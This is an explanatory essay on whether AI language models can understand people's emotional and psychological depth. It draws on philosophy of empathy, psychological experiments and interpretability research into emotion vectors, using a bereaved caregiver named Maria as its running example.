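# Can AI Systems Understand Human Emotional and Mental Depth, and How Could We Tell?

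## What does it mean to understand another person in depth?

Emotional understanding in artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system's real or apparent ability to work out what a person feels, thinks and wants. Labeling a sad message "sad" is easy, but people disagree about whether a system can understand someone in depth. This would include grasping conflicting or hidden feelings, motives the person would deny, and the weight that years of history give to a small remark. People also disagree about what counts as evidence of such understanding, since a system could write a fluent, sympathetic reply whether it had grasped all of this or none of it.

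Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers start with random numbers, run the program over a vast amount of writing, and after each prediction adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more likely. That writing includes novels, letters and advice columns, so predicting it well includes predicting what people say when they are hurt or hiding something. After this stage, the model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which can include further training on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. They now look increasingly to post-training for gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news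 account of an international scientific review. Post-training also shapes a model's tone, so a warm manner is not in itself evidence that the model has understood someone correctly.

Psychological depth means the parts of a person's inner life that a single emotion label misses: mixed feelings, concealed feelings, personal history, and motives unknown to the person. Suppose Maria gave up a teaching job to nurse her mother at home for six years, while her brother visited at Christmas. When their mother dies, Maria tells people she is relieved. She makes jokes at the funeral, then snaps at a friend who says her mother is at peace now. "Relieved" correctly labels what Maria feels, but it leaves out nearly everything one would want to know about her.

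Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Philosophers also call it mindreading. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. Suppose you think that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. You can then explain why he has gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there or use his absence to prepare a surprise party.

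Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels, while affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A person can have either without the other. A swindler can recognize a widow's loneliness and feel none of it, and a guest at the funeral can weep with Maria's family while misjudging why any of them is weeping. Functional understanding means using information about a person correctly across many tasks, regardless of what one experiences, if anything. A system would have it in Maria's case if it used the same facts sensibly when consoling her, advising her brother, and guessing what she would leave out of the eulogy. Phenomenal experience is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as what it is like for Maria to wake at the hour when she used to turn her mother in bed. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can understand a feeling without experience of that kind.

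### How people understand each other

According to the theory account, people have rough laws about how minds work, though they mostly can't state them. One such law is that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain act will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to do it. Defenders of the account disagree about whether children work out these laws from evidence, much as scientists do, or are born with many of them. A friend who uses such laws to understand Maria would reason that long illnesses exhaust caregivers, that exhausted people feel relief when the work stops, and that people who feel relief at a death often feel guilty about it.

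Simulation theorists think that people can understand others without most of this stock of knowledge about how minds work, because they can use their own minds as models. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, a simulated state arises, the simulator recognises what kind of state it is, and she then judges that the other person is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a comparison from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in which someone predicts how an airplane will behave in given weather either by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by building a model and testing it. Simulation is like the second method, except that people don't have to build the model because they use themselves.

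But a simulator must hold back her own preferences while she runs the other person's, which is hard. The simulation account therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people tend to ascribe to others what they would feel in their place. Daniel Dennett also raised the worry that simulation needs a theory to get started. If someone imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what she imagines depends on how much physics she knows. By the same reasoning, someone who knows little about Maria and imagines being her will learn mainly about herself.

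In *Empathy without Simulation*, the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe draws on therapists' and doctors' reports of their work to argue that empathy is centrally an openness to the possibility that another person's experience differs from one's own, followed by a joint exploration of how it differs, rather than a replication of that experience. The exploration is a long conversation in which the clinician asks, waits, offers an interpretation, revises it, and gradually places the experience among the person's projects, loves and disappointments. In one of Ratcliffe's cases against simulation, someone who lost a parent years ago tells a newly bereaved person "I know just how you feel", and she feels that he has not understood her at all. His own loss gave him good material for a simulation, but on Ratcliffe's reading he either treated her loss as an instance of a general type or projected his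 own grief onto hers, and either way he stopped attending to her. Replication would also fail with psychiatric patients who experience other people as if they were dead, with no inner life, because a doctor who replicated that experience would be unable to empathise with anyone, including the patient, while it lasted.

Ratcliffe accepts that simulation often helps by suggesting possibilities to explore, and that other writers use the word "empathy" for other things. On his account, being right about Maria is separate from being empathic towards her. An understanding of someone can stay vague and still be empathic, while an accurate description given too hastily can leave the person feeling unheard. This is awkward for anyone who wants to test understanding, because a test that marks answers right or wrong measures only accuracy.

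For accuracy, at least, experiments favour asking people about themselves over imagining their perspective. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments to test whether telling people to imagine another person's perspective improves their guesses about that person. About two thirds of the 336 people they surveyed expected that it would. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy on tasks that included reading facial expressions, spotting fake smiles and lies, and predicting a spouse's tastes. It did make people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

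The last experiment used 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Predictors who could use any strategy got an average of 4.9 exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got about 4. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. Across all the groups, predictors believed they had about 14 right, but the average was about 6. Those who had asked their partner were no more confident than those who had not.

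Guessing someone's exact answer on a seven-point scale is a strict test, and opinions of this sort are very different from grief. The result doesn't refute the simulation account, because the people without instructions may have been simulating anyway. It suggests only that extra imagining adds little when the imaginer lacks the facts. Asking also had a limited benefit, since partners who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half. But the researchers had picked statements on which one opinion tells little about another.

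These accounts imply different requirements for a machine. If people understand each other by applying a theory, a system that has learned enough generalisations about minds might do the same. If they do it by reusing their own feelings, a system without feelings would need another method. If Ratcliffe is right, no single reply, however apt, can show that a system understands someone. An evaluator would have to follow a whole conversation to see whether the system asks questions and whether it revises its interpretation when the person says something unexpected.

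### Six things one might understand about Maria

Suppose that somebody claims to understand Maria. At least six different achievements could lie behind the claim.

The least demanding kind of understanding is naming a feeling. Maria is relieved and has told everyone, so a program that only searched her messages for emotion words would identify the feeling correctly. An observer can name her relief and still assume it is all she feels.

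Seeing that Maria's feelings are mixed means recognising that the same event has left her both relieved and bereft, and that she may be ashamed of the relief. This recognition can also be shallow. A leaflet for bereaved carers may well mention relief and guilt together, and a guest who has read one can attribute both to Maria without having noticed anything about her, while laughing at her jokes along with everybody else.

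Maria's cousin does not laugh. She notices that Maria jokes whenever somebody mentions the last few months, and concludes that Maria is hiding something. Noticing that a person is hiding something takes attention to that person in particular, to her timing and the subjects she avoids. But the cousin has lived abroad for years, so she doesn't know what Maria is hiding, or why the remark about peace was the only one that stung that day.

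Explaining that requires knowing about the six years. Perhaps the mother was frightened and often cruel towards the end, and "at peace" makes that time sound gentle when it was not. Or perhaps Maria heard one more person ask about her mother's rest when nobody had asked about her own. Both explanations use her history to give the remark its meaning, and both fit everything that has happened so far. The trouble with explaining after the event is that a good storyteller can always find an explanation that fits.

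Now Maria's brother wants to sell the house. If she thinks of it as the place where she lost six years, she may want it sold by spring. If she sees it as the only proof that those years happened, she will fight him. Predicting her reaction to something new can distinguish between explanations that fit her past behavior equally well, so an observer with a good explanation of her behavior at the funeral may still guess wrong about the house. Conversely, her brother may know from decades of phone calls that she will agree at once and call back furious the next day, but have no idea why.

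Maria herself may lack the understanding that the brother lacks. Suppose she sincerely believes she opposes the sale because the market is poor. She actually opposes it because she was indispensable in that house for six years and does not know who she is when nobody needs her. Seeing what a person does not see in herself is the hardest of the six, and therapists regard it as part of their work. Carl Rogers, whom Ratcliffe quotes, wrote about voicing meanings "of which the client is scarcely aware".

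Such cases are also a problem for simulation. Ratcliffe draws on the philosopher Peter Goldie's argument that some traits and moods shape a person's experience as they do partly because she does not notice them. An observer who recognises such a trait cannot reproduce its effect in himself, because it has that effect only while unrecognised, and an observer who does not recognise it has nothing to reproduce. If Goldie is right, this kind of insight into Maria requires looking at her partly from outside rather than seeing the world exactly as she does.

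It is also very hard to check. Maria can confirm that she is relieved. But if she denies that she needs to be needed, the observer may be wrong or the motive may be well hidden, and an observer who treats every denial as confirmation could never discover a mistake. Suggesting the motive to her may even change the facts. Ratcliffe points out that an empathic exchange reshapes the experience it explores, so Maria might come to see the house in terms of that need because somebody suggested it.

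Anyone who asks whether a chatbot understands Maria therefore has to say which kind of understanding they mean. A system could be good at explaining her from her history, because it has learned from the many such explanations in novels and case studies, but poor at noticing what she conceals when the only sign is a pause that the text doesn't record.

### Understanding depends on both people

These achievements depend on Maria as well as the observer, since she jokes with some people and might talk to others. The best-known argument that understanding depends on both people comes from research on autism. Psychologists have long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a deficit in theory of mind. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Damian Milton (2012) instead describes a double empathy problem, in which two people of very different dispositions fail to understand each other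 and the failure belongs to both. He argues that non-autistic people credit themselves with empathy, yet when they apply it to autistic people it is "often wildly inaccurate" and may feel invasive to the autistic person. Milton thinks many autistic people have gained more insight into non-autistic society than non-autistic people have into them, perhaps because they need it to get by.

Some evidence supports the claim that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked 97 adults in Britain and Japan to move two triangles around a touch screen to depict mental states and plain actions, and then to interpret one another's animations. The British non-autistic adults were worse at interpreting animations made by autistic people, as an earlier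 study had also found, but the Japanese sample did not show this pattern. The British adults' difficulty extended to plain actions, so unfamiliarity with how autistic people move may explain it better than unfamiliarity with how they think.

The companion idea, that people better understand others like themselves, has fared worse. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 people pass a story along chains, each person retelling it to the next, and found that chains mixing autistic and non-autistic people lost detail faster than chains of one kind. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the work with 311 people at three sites and found that mixed chains did as well as the others. The data were about eight times more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included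 it for the fictional story, and 125 times more likely for a factual passage. Retelling a story differs from knowing how the teller feels, but *Do you feel me?*, a 2024 paper on empathic accuracy (how closely an observer's guess matches what the person reported), describes a similar result with faces. Non-autistic observers recognised photographed expressions of autistic people less well than those of non-autistic people, and autistic observers were equally poor at reading the autistic faces. Critics also say the double empathy problem is too loosely specified to yield predictions that could fail, and Schuster and colleagues take this complaint seriously.

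The modest part of Milton's claim still holds, and it matters for judging a machine. Misunderstanding between people is ordinary, and it isn't always the observer's fault. Maria's friend meant well and still chose the one phrase that hurt. The partners in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues had been together for ten years on average, yet without asking they missed the exact answer on three quarters of the statements. Expecting perfect insight from a system would hold it to a standard that no spouse or sibling meets. A fairer comparison has to specify which person is trying to understand Maria, how much that person already knows about her, and whether she talks to the machine the way she talks to that person.

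## Does understanding a feeling require having it?

People often say that nobody can understand grief who has not been through it. If that is right, a machine that has been through nothing cannot understand Maria, however much it has read. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To understand someone's grief fully is partly to know what grief is like.
2. Only someone who has felt grief, or something similar enough, can know what it is like.
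3. Present AI systems feel nothing.
4. So present AI systems cannot fully understand anyone's grief.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. The conclusion rules out only full understanding and leaves open how much a system could understand without feeling anything.

Two thought experiments support the idea that knowing what an experience is like depends on having had it. In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, an animal that finds its way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. He argued that a zoologist could learn everything about the bat's brain and behaviour without learning what this is like, because nothing in human experience comes close enough. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision there. When she first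 sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later gave up that argument, but one can share the intuition that Mary learns something without accepting his conclusion. A language model is in Mary's position with respect to grief, except that it cannot go on to have the experience.

Both examples concern perception, but the philosopher Olivia Bailey makes a similar case for emotions with her idea of "humane understanding". *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (Currie, 2026) explains that a person achieves it by having some feeling of her own and then making sense of another person's emotion. A guest at the funeral might infer that Maria snapped because the word "peace" misdescribed her mother's last months. A guest with humane understanding would also feel some of the sting and, through that feeling, see why snapping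 made sense.

Currie also suggests that a system with no emotions at all may be unable to make sense of emotion concepts. This is a much stronger claim than the four-step argument above. If it were true, such a system could not properly understand even the word "relieved". Under the four-step argument, it could still understand a good deal about relief and grief, but not what they are like.

### Attention, cost and choice

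Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) claim in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that no improvement in design or computing power could give AI the empathy that medical care needs. They grant that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, but they think it can't have clinical empathy, which they define as emotion-guided imagining of what a moment, or a stretch of life, feels like or means to the patient. They warn that a system with only cognitive empathy would resemble a psychopath, who reads people well and feels no remorse.

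Their argument concerns attention. A carer has to pick out what matters to this patient from a mass of irrelevant detail. She does this by attending, which is something an agent does, and her wish to help guides her attention. They conclude that an AI system, which has neither agency nor that wish, can pick out what matters only by accident. They say explicitly that their argument does not rest on what feelings are like. In their view, the patient needs felt experiences in order to feel understood, but the role of any particular experience in the carer is an open question.

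The last step is weak. A pocket calculator doesn't want to add correctly, yet nobody thinks its sums are right by luck. If a system repeatedly found the sentence that mattered in patients' stories, its training would explain its success. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that the trainers would then deserve the credit, and that care has to come from the carer. That may be a good reason not to call the system caring, but it is no reason to expect the system to be wrong about patients. Their comparison with psychopaths supports the same conclusion. According to *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch*, a 2013 review, psychopaths have normal, if not higher, cognitive empathy but lack emotional reactions to others.

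They also argue, following Wittgenstein, that people don't recognise sadness in others by matching outward signs to their own inner states and inferring that the other person feels the same. They think AI could only use this kind of inference. But this describes language models poorly, since a program that learns from text how people talk about sadness doesn't need to compare anyone with itself.

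One of their points does bear on accuracy, though. They report that patients often hold back what matters at first. A patient hints at it, saying anxiously that the headache just kept coming back, and tells the rest only if the doctor seems to register its importance. If patients held back more from a machine, it would have fewer facts and would understand them less well. Since asking was what helped the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues, a loss of candour could reduce accuracy a good deal. But this wouldn't be a limit in principle, because it depends on how people treat machines, which researchers can observe and which may change.

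In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) offers two explanations for why people like empathic messages from AI until they learn that an AI wrote them. The first is that once people know a machine wrote the words, they can no longer sense that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is valuable partly because it is demanding and limited, so giving it to one person means choosing not to give it to another. Because "AI entails no emotional or time cost", its sympathy is not a sign of the recipient's importance.

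Perry's point about sacrifice and choice explains why empathy matters to the person who receives it. If a friend gives up a weekend to sit with Maria, she can see that she matters to him, but the sacrifice doesn't make him better at guessing what she will do about the house. He may even get tired and stop asking questions. So one can agree with Perry and still think a system could describe Maria's state of mind more accurately than her friend does.

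People seem to make a similar distinction. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which participants rated AI-written messages that stressed different sides of empathy. When the messages showed an understanding of the reader's situation, participants rated them almost the same whether they believed a human or an AI had written them. When the messages expressed shared feeling or concern, participants found them more empathic if they believed a human had written them. These ratings measure how much empathy people attribute to a machine, but not whether it understood anyone correctly.

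Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that Perry judges artificial empathy by the wrong systems. Today's chatbots respond with the same sympathy to everyone, so nobody feels singled out. They argue that a fair test would use a system tuned to one person, which treated that person as more important than any other and showed more empathy as the relationship deepened. They also deny that the recipient's attitude determines the value of empathy, since a parent's empathy does not lose its value because the child doubts it. Attitudes can also change. In one experiment they cite, people led to believe that a chatbot had a caring motive found it more empathetic than did people who believed it was manipulative or had no motive, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated system.

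This objection works better against Perry than against the argument about grief. An experiment that changes how caring a chatbot seems does not change whether it cares. A system that a company has tuned to put Maria first has not chosen her over anyone, and Perry could reply that the choice is what matters. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that AI may be unable to share a person's feelings, and that there may be obstacles in principle to full artificial empathy. They deny that recipients' attitudes are among those obstacles.

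### Does every use require the feeling?

Whether understanding grief includes knowing what it feels like depends on what the understanding is for. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) collect the many things researchers have meant by empathy and argue that different uses need different combinations of them. They compare three medical systems. The first answers patients' questions online, and its tone must leave them willing to follow the advice and ask again. The second reminds elderly or disabled people to take their medicine and keeps them company, so it must respond to each user's needs and vulnerabilities. The third has the most demanding role, providing therapy or care through a long illness, and its makers want patients to feel truly cared for. Some writers hold that such patients must sense real feeling in whoever looks after them.

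Schaich Borg and Read quote a definition of empathy by the philosopher Joel Smith that assumes the disputed premise. On Smith's account, A empathises with B only if A is aware of B's state and of what being in that state feels like, and on that basis is aware of how B feels. By this definition, a being that had never felt anything could not empathise. But Schaich Borg and Read list consciousness and accuracy as separate requirements, and each can occur without the other. A person can pass the usual tests of empathic accuracy, which ask what someone in a photograph is feeling, without having any particular feeling herself. Someone who wrongly believes that a friend is sad, feels sad with her and tries to comfort her has shown empathy on many accounts.

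The premise is therefore reasonable for Smith's kind of empathy, but much less so for answering medical questions. *In praise of empathic AI* goes further in this practical direction, leaving aside whether machines are empathic and looking at whether people benefit from feeling heard. That is a fair question, but answering it can't show whether the machine understood.

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that Jackson's scientist already understands the word "blue" before she has seen the color, but incompletely, much as someone can understand "two" without knowing that it is the square root of four. If grief works like this, the numbered argument shows that something is missing from a machine's understanding, but not how much. To find out how much, one can look at what people who lack a particular experience get wrong.

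### People who judge what they have never felt

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked how well such people judge the pain of others. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, the twelve patients did not wince or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them hard or applied heat of 50 degrees. They then rated how much various events would hurt somebody else, from a mosquito bite to dental drilling without a painkiller. They also judged pain from faces and watched video clips of accidents, such as a boxer straining an ankle and a woman falling on a treadmill, in which nobody's expression or cries revealed the pain.

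The patients rated the described events much as the comparison group did and were about equally ready to see pain in faces. But they gave the accident clips clearly lower ratings, varied more among themselves, and reacted to the clips with less distress. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, these pain judgements were strongly related to questionnaire scores for emotional empathy. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people do not necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others and feel empathy for it. But people without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain, especially when the other person shows no emotion.

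A second study by Danziger's group looked at how patients who can't feel pain empathize with people in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that thirteen patients and thirteen healthy people watched injuries and pained faces while their brains were scanned. Two regions that researchers associate with pain became active in both groups. This counts against the idea that activity there shows observers replaying their own pain, since the patients had no physical pain to replay. Among the patients, but not the healthy people, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline regions that help people take another's perspective. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that empathy is "far from automatic" for these patients, and suggested that they may relate the pain they see to emotional pain they have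 felt.

That suggestion limits what the studies can show about machines. The patients cannot feel a burn, but they can be lonely, frightened or bereaved. The 2024 paper *Pain suffering and the self* points out that they also feel distress when they look at pictures of injured bodies. Healthy people can also use feelings they have had to understand ones they haven't. In Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety's *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, the participants had all felt pain, but never from a soft touch. When they considered patients who felt pain at a soft touch but none during surgical procedures, their brains responded in regions that also respond to more ordinary pain.

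Some evidence links people's own feelings to their responses to other people's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, a 2017 study, found that when hypnosis dulls people's own pain, their brains also respond less to pain in others. The 2013 review also reports that people with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying and expressing their own emotions, show weaker brain responses to others' pain and score low on empathy questionnaires. Neither finding shows that people must have a feeling to judge it accurately in others. A weaker brain response doesn't establish that someone's judgement is wrong, and a low questionnaire score may mean that someone shares others' feelings less but recognises them no less accurately.

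Colour gives a cleaner test of what people can learn from language, because someone blind from birth has never seen any. John Locke thought that such a person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still think yellow is a texture. In 1978 Gloria Marmor gave participants 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. According to The American Scholar, people blind since infancy arranged the colours much as sighted people did, though their answers varied more and they swapped a few neighbouring colours, such as purple and violet.

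Knowing how colours relate to each other is different from knowing what colour a particular thing is. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked twenty people born blind and twenty sighted people to sort the names of thirty animals by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the match between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

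Colour was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This works for shape and texture, which are tied to the kind of animal, but fails for colour, which mostly isn't. It also works better for broad groups than for the animals within them. Nearly all the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but 30% said that elephants have fur. Of the blind participants, 55% correctly answered that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted participants, who had presumably seen pictures of sharks without noticing scales.

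Kim and colleagues later tested whether blind people can reason about colour or merely know scattered facts about it. They compared twenty people born blind with nineteen sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. But the two groups reasoned alike about which things would share a colour, including objects the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations. So the blind participants had a better grasp of why things have their colours than of which colours they have.

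A language model also learns about feelings from other people's words, so these results suggest that it could learn how relief, guilt and grief relate, and why a long illness tends to produce all three. Its typical mistake might be to assume that Maria feels whatever bereaved daughters usually feel, much as blind participants reasoned about elephants. More facts about her would reduce that mistake, as they would for a person. In the pain study, the patients did as well as anyone when the researchers described an injury in words, and worst when they had to judge from the event alone. A text-only chatbot mostly gets events in words, so it may avoid the task the patients found hardest, unless Maria reports only what happened and not how it felt.

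None of this refutes the claim that one must have felt something similar to know what a feeling is like. Nobody in these studies claimed that blind people know what red looks like. But the claim is vague about how similar the feeling must be. If it must be very similar, hardly anyone at the funeral can know what Maria's grief is like, since none of them nursed her mother for six years. If any distress is similar enough, the pain-insensitive patients meet the requirement for knowing what pain is like, and nearly everyone meets it for nearly every feeling. A machine that feels nothing would still not meet it. Studies of people can't show how much understanding such a machine would lack, because every participant has felt something, so the machines themselves would have to be tested.

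### Do present systems feel nothing?

Currie is confident that ChatGPT has no emotions, arguing that it has no body to realise them and no state of the world that it prefers for itself. She notes that it reports being unable to act out of love or compassion. This self-report is poor evidence, because post-training shapes how a model describes itself, and developers could just as easily train one to profess love. The lack of a body matters more if William James was right that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Researchers have found emotion vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, but a system could represent fear without being afraid.

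It seems reasonable to assume for the sake of argument that present AI systems feel nothing, but nobody has shown this. Even if a language model did feel something, that wouldn't establish that it knows what grief is like, because its feelings might be as different from Maria's grief as a bat's echolocation is from human sight.

Vaidya challenges the assumption in another way, arguing that some emotions do not consist of feelings. Suppose Maria is angry with her brother. According to Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher Vaidya quotes, her anger requires her to believe that he willingly did serious damage to her or someone close to her, and that he deserves punishment. Now suppose Maria uses her years of training in meditation and breathing to calm down. Her pulse slows and the hot feeling fades, but she still judges that her brother wronged her and may act on that judgement next week. Vaidya concludes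 that she is still angry. If so, neither the feeling nor the bodily change is essential to anger, and a machine that could make the right judgement could be angry too.

Vaidya adds that the machine would need general intelligence and access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning and guiding action. It would not need phenomenal experience. It would also have to make real judgements, and John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that manipulating symbols isn't enough for that. An opponent might say that as Maria calms down, one kind of anger gives way to another, each with its own feeling. Vaidya replies that this would mean a new kind of anger with every drop in her pulse, even drops too small for her to notice.

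That reply is fair, but Maria learned what anger was by feeling it. Her case shows at most that an episode of anger can outlast the feeling, and what remains could also be called a grievance rather than anger. It does not show that something that had never felt anything could be angry. Vaidya also makes exceptions for sympathy, empathy and compassion, treating them as essentially feelings. On this account, a machine might one day be angry with Maria's brother but still be unable to sympathize with Maria.

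Vaidya's argument helps clarify what there is to understand about a feeling. If Maria's anger is largely a judgement about her brother, anyone who grasps that judgement has grasped most of her anger. Nussbaum thinks the same of grief, and says that a slow pulse and low blood pressure would be no reason to deny that she was grieving. Vaidya argues the point only for anger, and grief looks like a harder case because for many people it consists mostly of the hours spent missing someone.

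### What the argument would rule out in Maria's case

Even if all three premises are true, a system could name Maria's relief, because she has told everyone about it. It could recognise that she is relieved and bereft at once, as any reader of the leaflet for carers could. It could base its predictions about the house on knowledge of her habits, as her brother does. And if Goldie is right, sharing her feelings would be of limited help in seeing a motive she does not see herself.

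It is less clear whether a system without feelings could notice that Maria is hiding something. The pain-insensitive patients were least accurate at judging pain when the injured person showed none, and such a system might likewise underestimate distress that she keeps out of her messages. This would make the task harder, but the numbered argument doesn't imply that it is impossible.

Of the six, the argument directly affects only explaining Maria's reaction from her history, and it would rule out only part of that. A system could correctly work out why the word "peace" stung. But if Bailey is right, it could not feel any of the sting and understand through that feeling why snapping made sense. Nor could it know what her grief is like, though her brother may not know that either.

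## What do language models represent about people's feelings?

Much of what people write depends on how they feel, so tracking feelings helps a language model predict text. Angry customers word their messages differently from satisfied ones, and a character in a novel who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of research at the company that makes the Claude models. Suppose the next line of a story is Maria's reply to a friend who has just told her that her mother is at peace now. If Maria is only relieved, she will probably agree, but if she is also bereft and angry, she may well snap. A model that has registered her feelings will predict her reply better, which is what its training rewards.

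Early evidence came from a much simpler network in 2017, which learned only to predict the next byte of text (roughly one character) and developed a single "sentiment neuron" in the process (Hollowell, 2026, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). The argument from prediction gives only a reason to expect that models track feelings, since a model might also predict well by learning which words tend to appear together. To tell whether a model tracks feelings, researchers have to look at what happens inside it while it processes text.

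### How to find an emotion vector

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list layer by layer. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, the list has 4,608 numbers and the model has 46 layers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion.

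Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write paragraph-long stories about characters who felt each one. The model wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about guilt had to convey it through, say, a tight chest and an accident that the character never reported.

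The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. They started at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged over the rest of each story. Averaging again over all the guilt stories gives a typical guilt activation, but much of it reflects what every story has in common, such as being a short piece of English fiction. So they subtracted the average for all the emotions:

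guilt vector = average activation for guilt stories − average activation across all emotions

Some of what remained still had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most, taking enough to account for half the variation. They then subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. To measure how strongly a new passage activates the guilt vector, they multiply each number in the passage's activation by the matching number in the vector and add the products. A high total means the activation points in the direction of guilt. Most of the readings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

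The vectors passed some basic checks. In a large collection of other documents, each responded most to passages that showed its emotion. Similar emotions had similar vectors. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main axis of variation correlated with how pleasant people find each emotion (r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The second axis correlated with arousal, or how intense the emotion is (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this, since they expected a much simpler program might produce a similar pattern.

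### Is it more than vocabulary?

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied Anthropic's recipe to a simpler program that uses static word vectors, lists of numbers that record which other words a word tends to appear near. Each word has only one list, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". The test used 709 stories about twelve emotions, written by another model under the same ban on naming the emotion. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, which discards their order. On topics held back for testing, the averages picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Directions built from the twelve emotion words alone, with no stories, got 28% to 33%.

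The ban removes the word "grief" from a story but leaves related words such as "funeral" and "black coat". If averaged word vectors perform this well, detecting an emotion in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model understands anything. Barenholtz suggests that better evidence comes from two kinds of experiment whose results averaged word vectors cannot reproduce. In one, researchers change a text's emotional meaning with very little change to its wording. In the other, they alter the model's activations and see what it does.

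Anthropic's best-known example of the first kind involves Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. A user mentions taking some for back pain, and only the dose varies between prompts. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model replies, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, feels great, and wants help getting more. The early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger one. The prompts differ by only one digit, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the message.

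But the user in this example isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the activity fits the danger the user is in, not the feeling the user expresses. It shows that the model has grasped something about the situation. An observer needs that to understand a person, but can have it and still know little about the person.

Another of their examples is closer to Maria's case. A user married for ten years says things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes a big anniversary party in identical words. The difference between the two versions mostly disappears in the early layers once the wording is the same, but it persists in the late layers. Just before the reply, the "happy" vector is much more active in the good version. So the model represents the party's emotional meaning differently depending on what came before, much as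 someone who knows about the six years hears Maria's jokes differently. However, the prompt states the relevant history in half a sentence, and the model only has to carry it forward to the description of the party.

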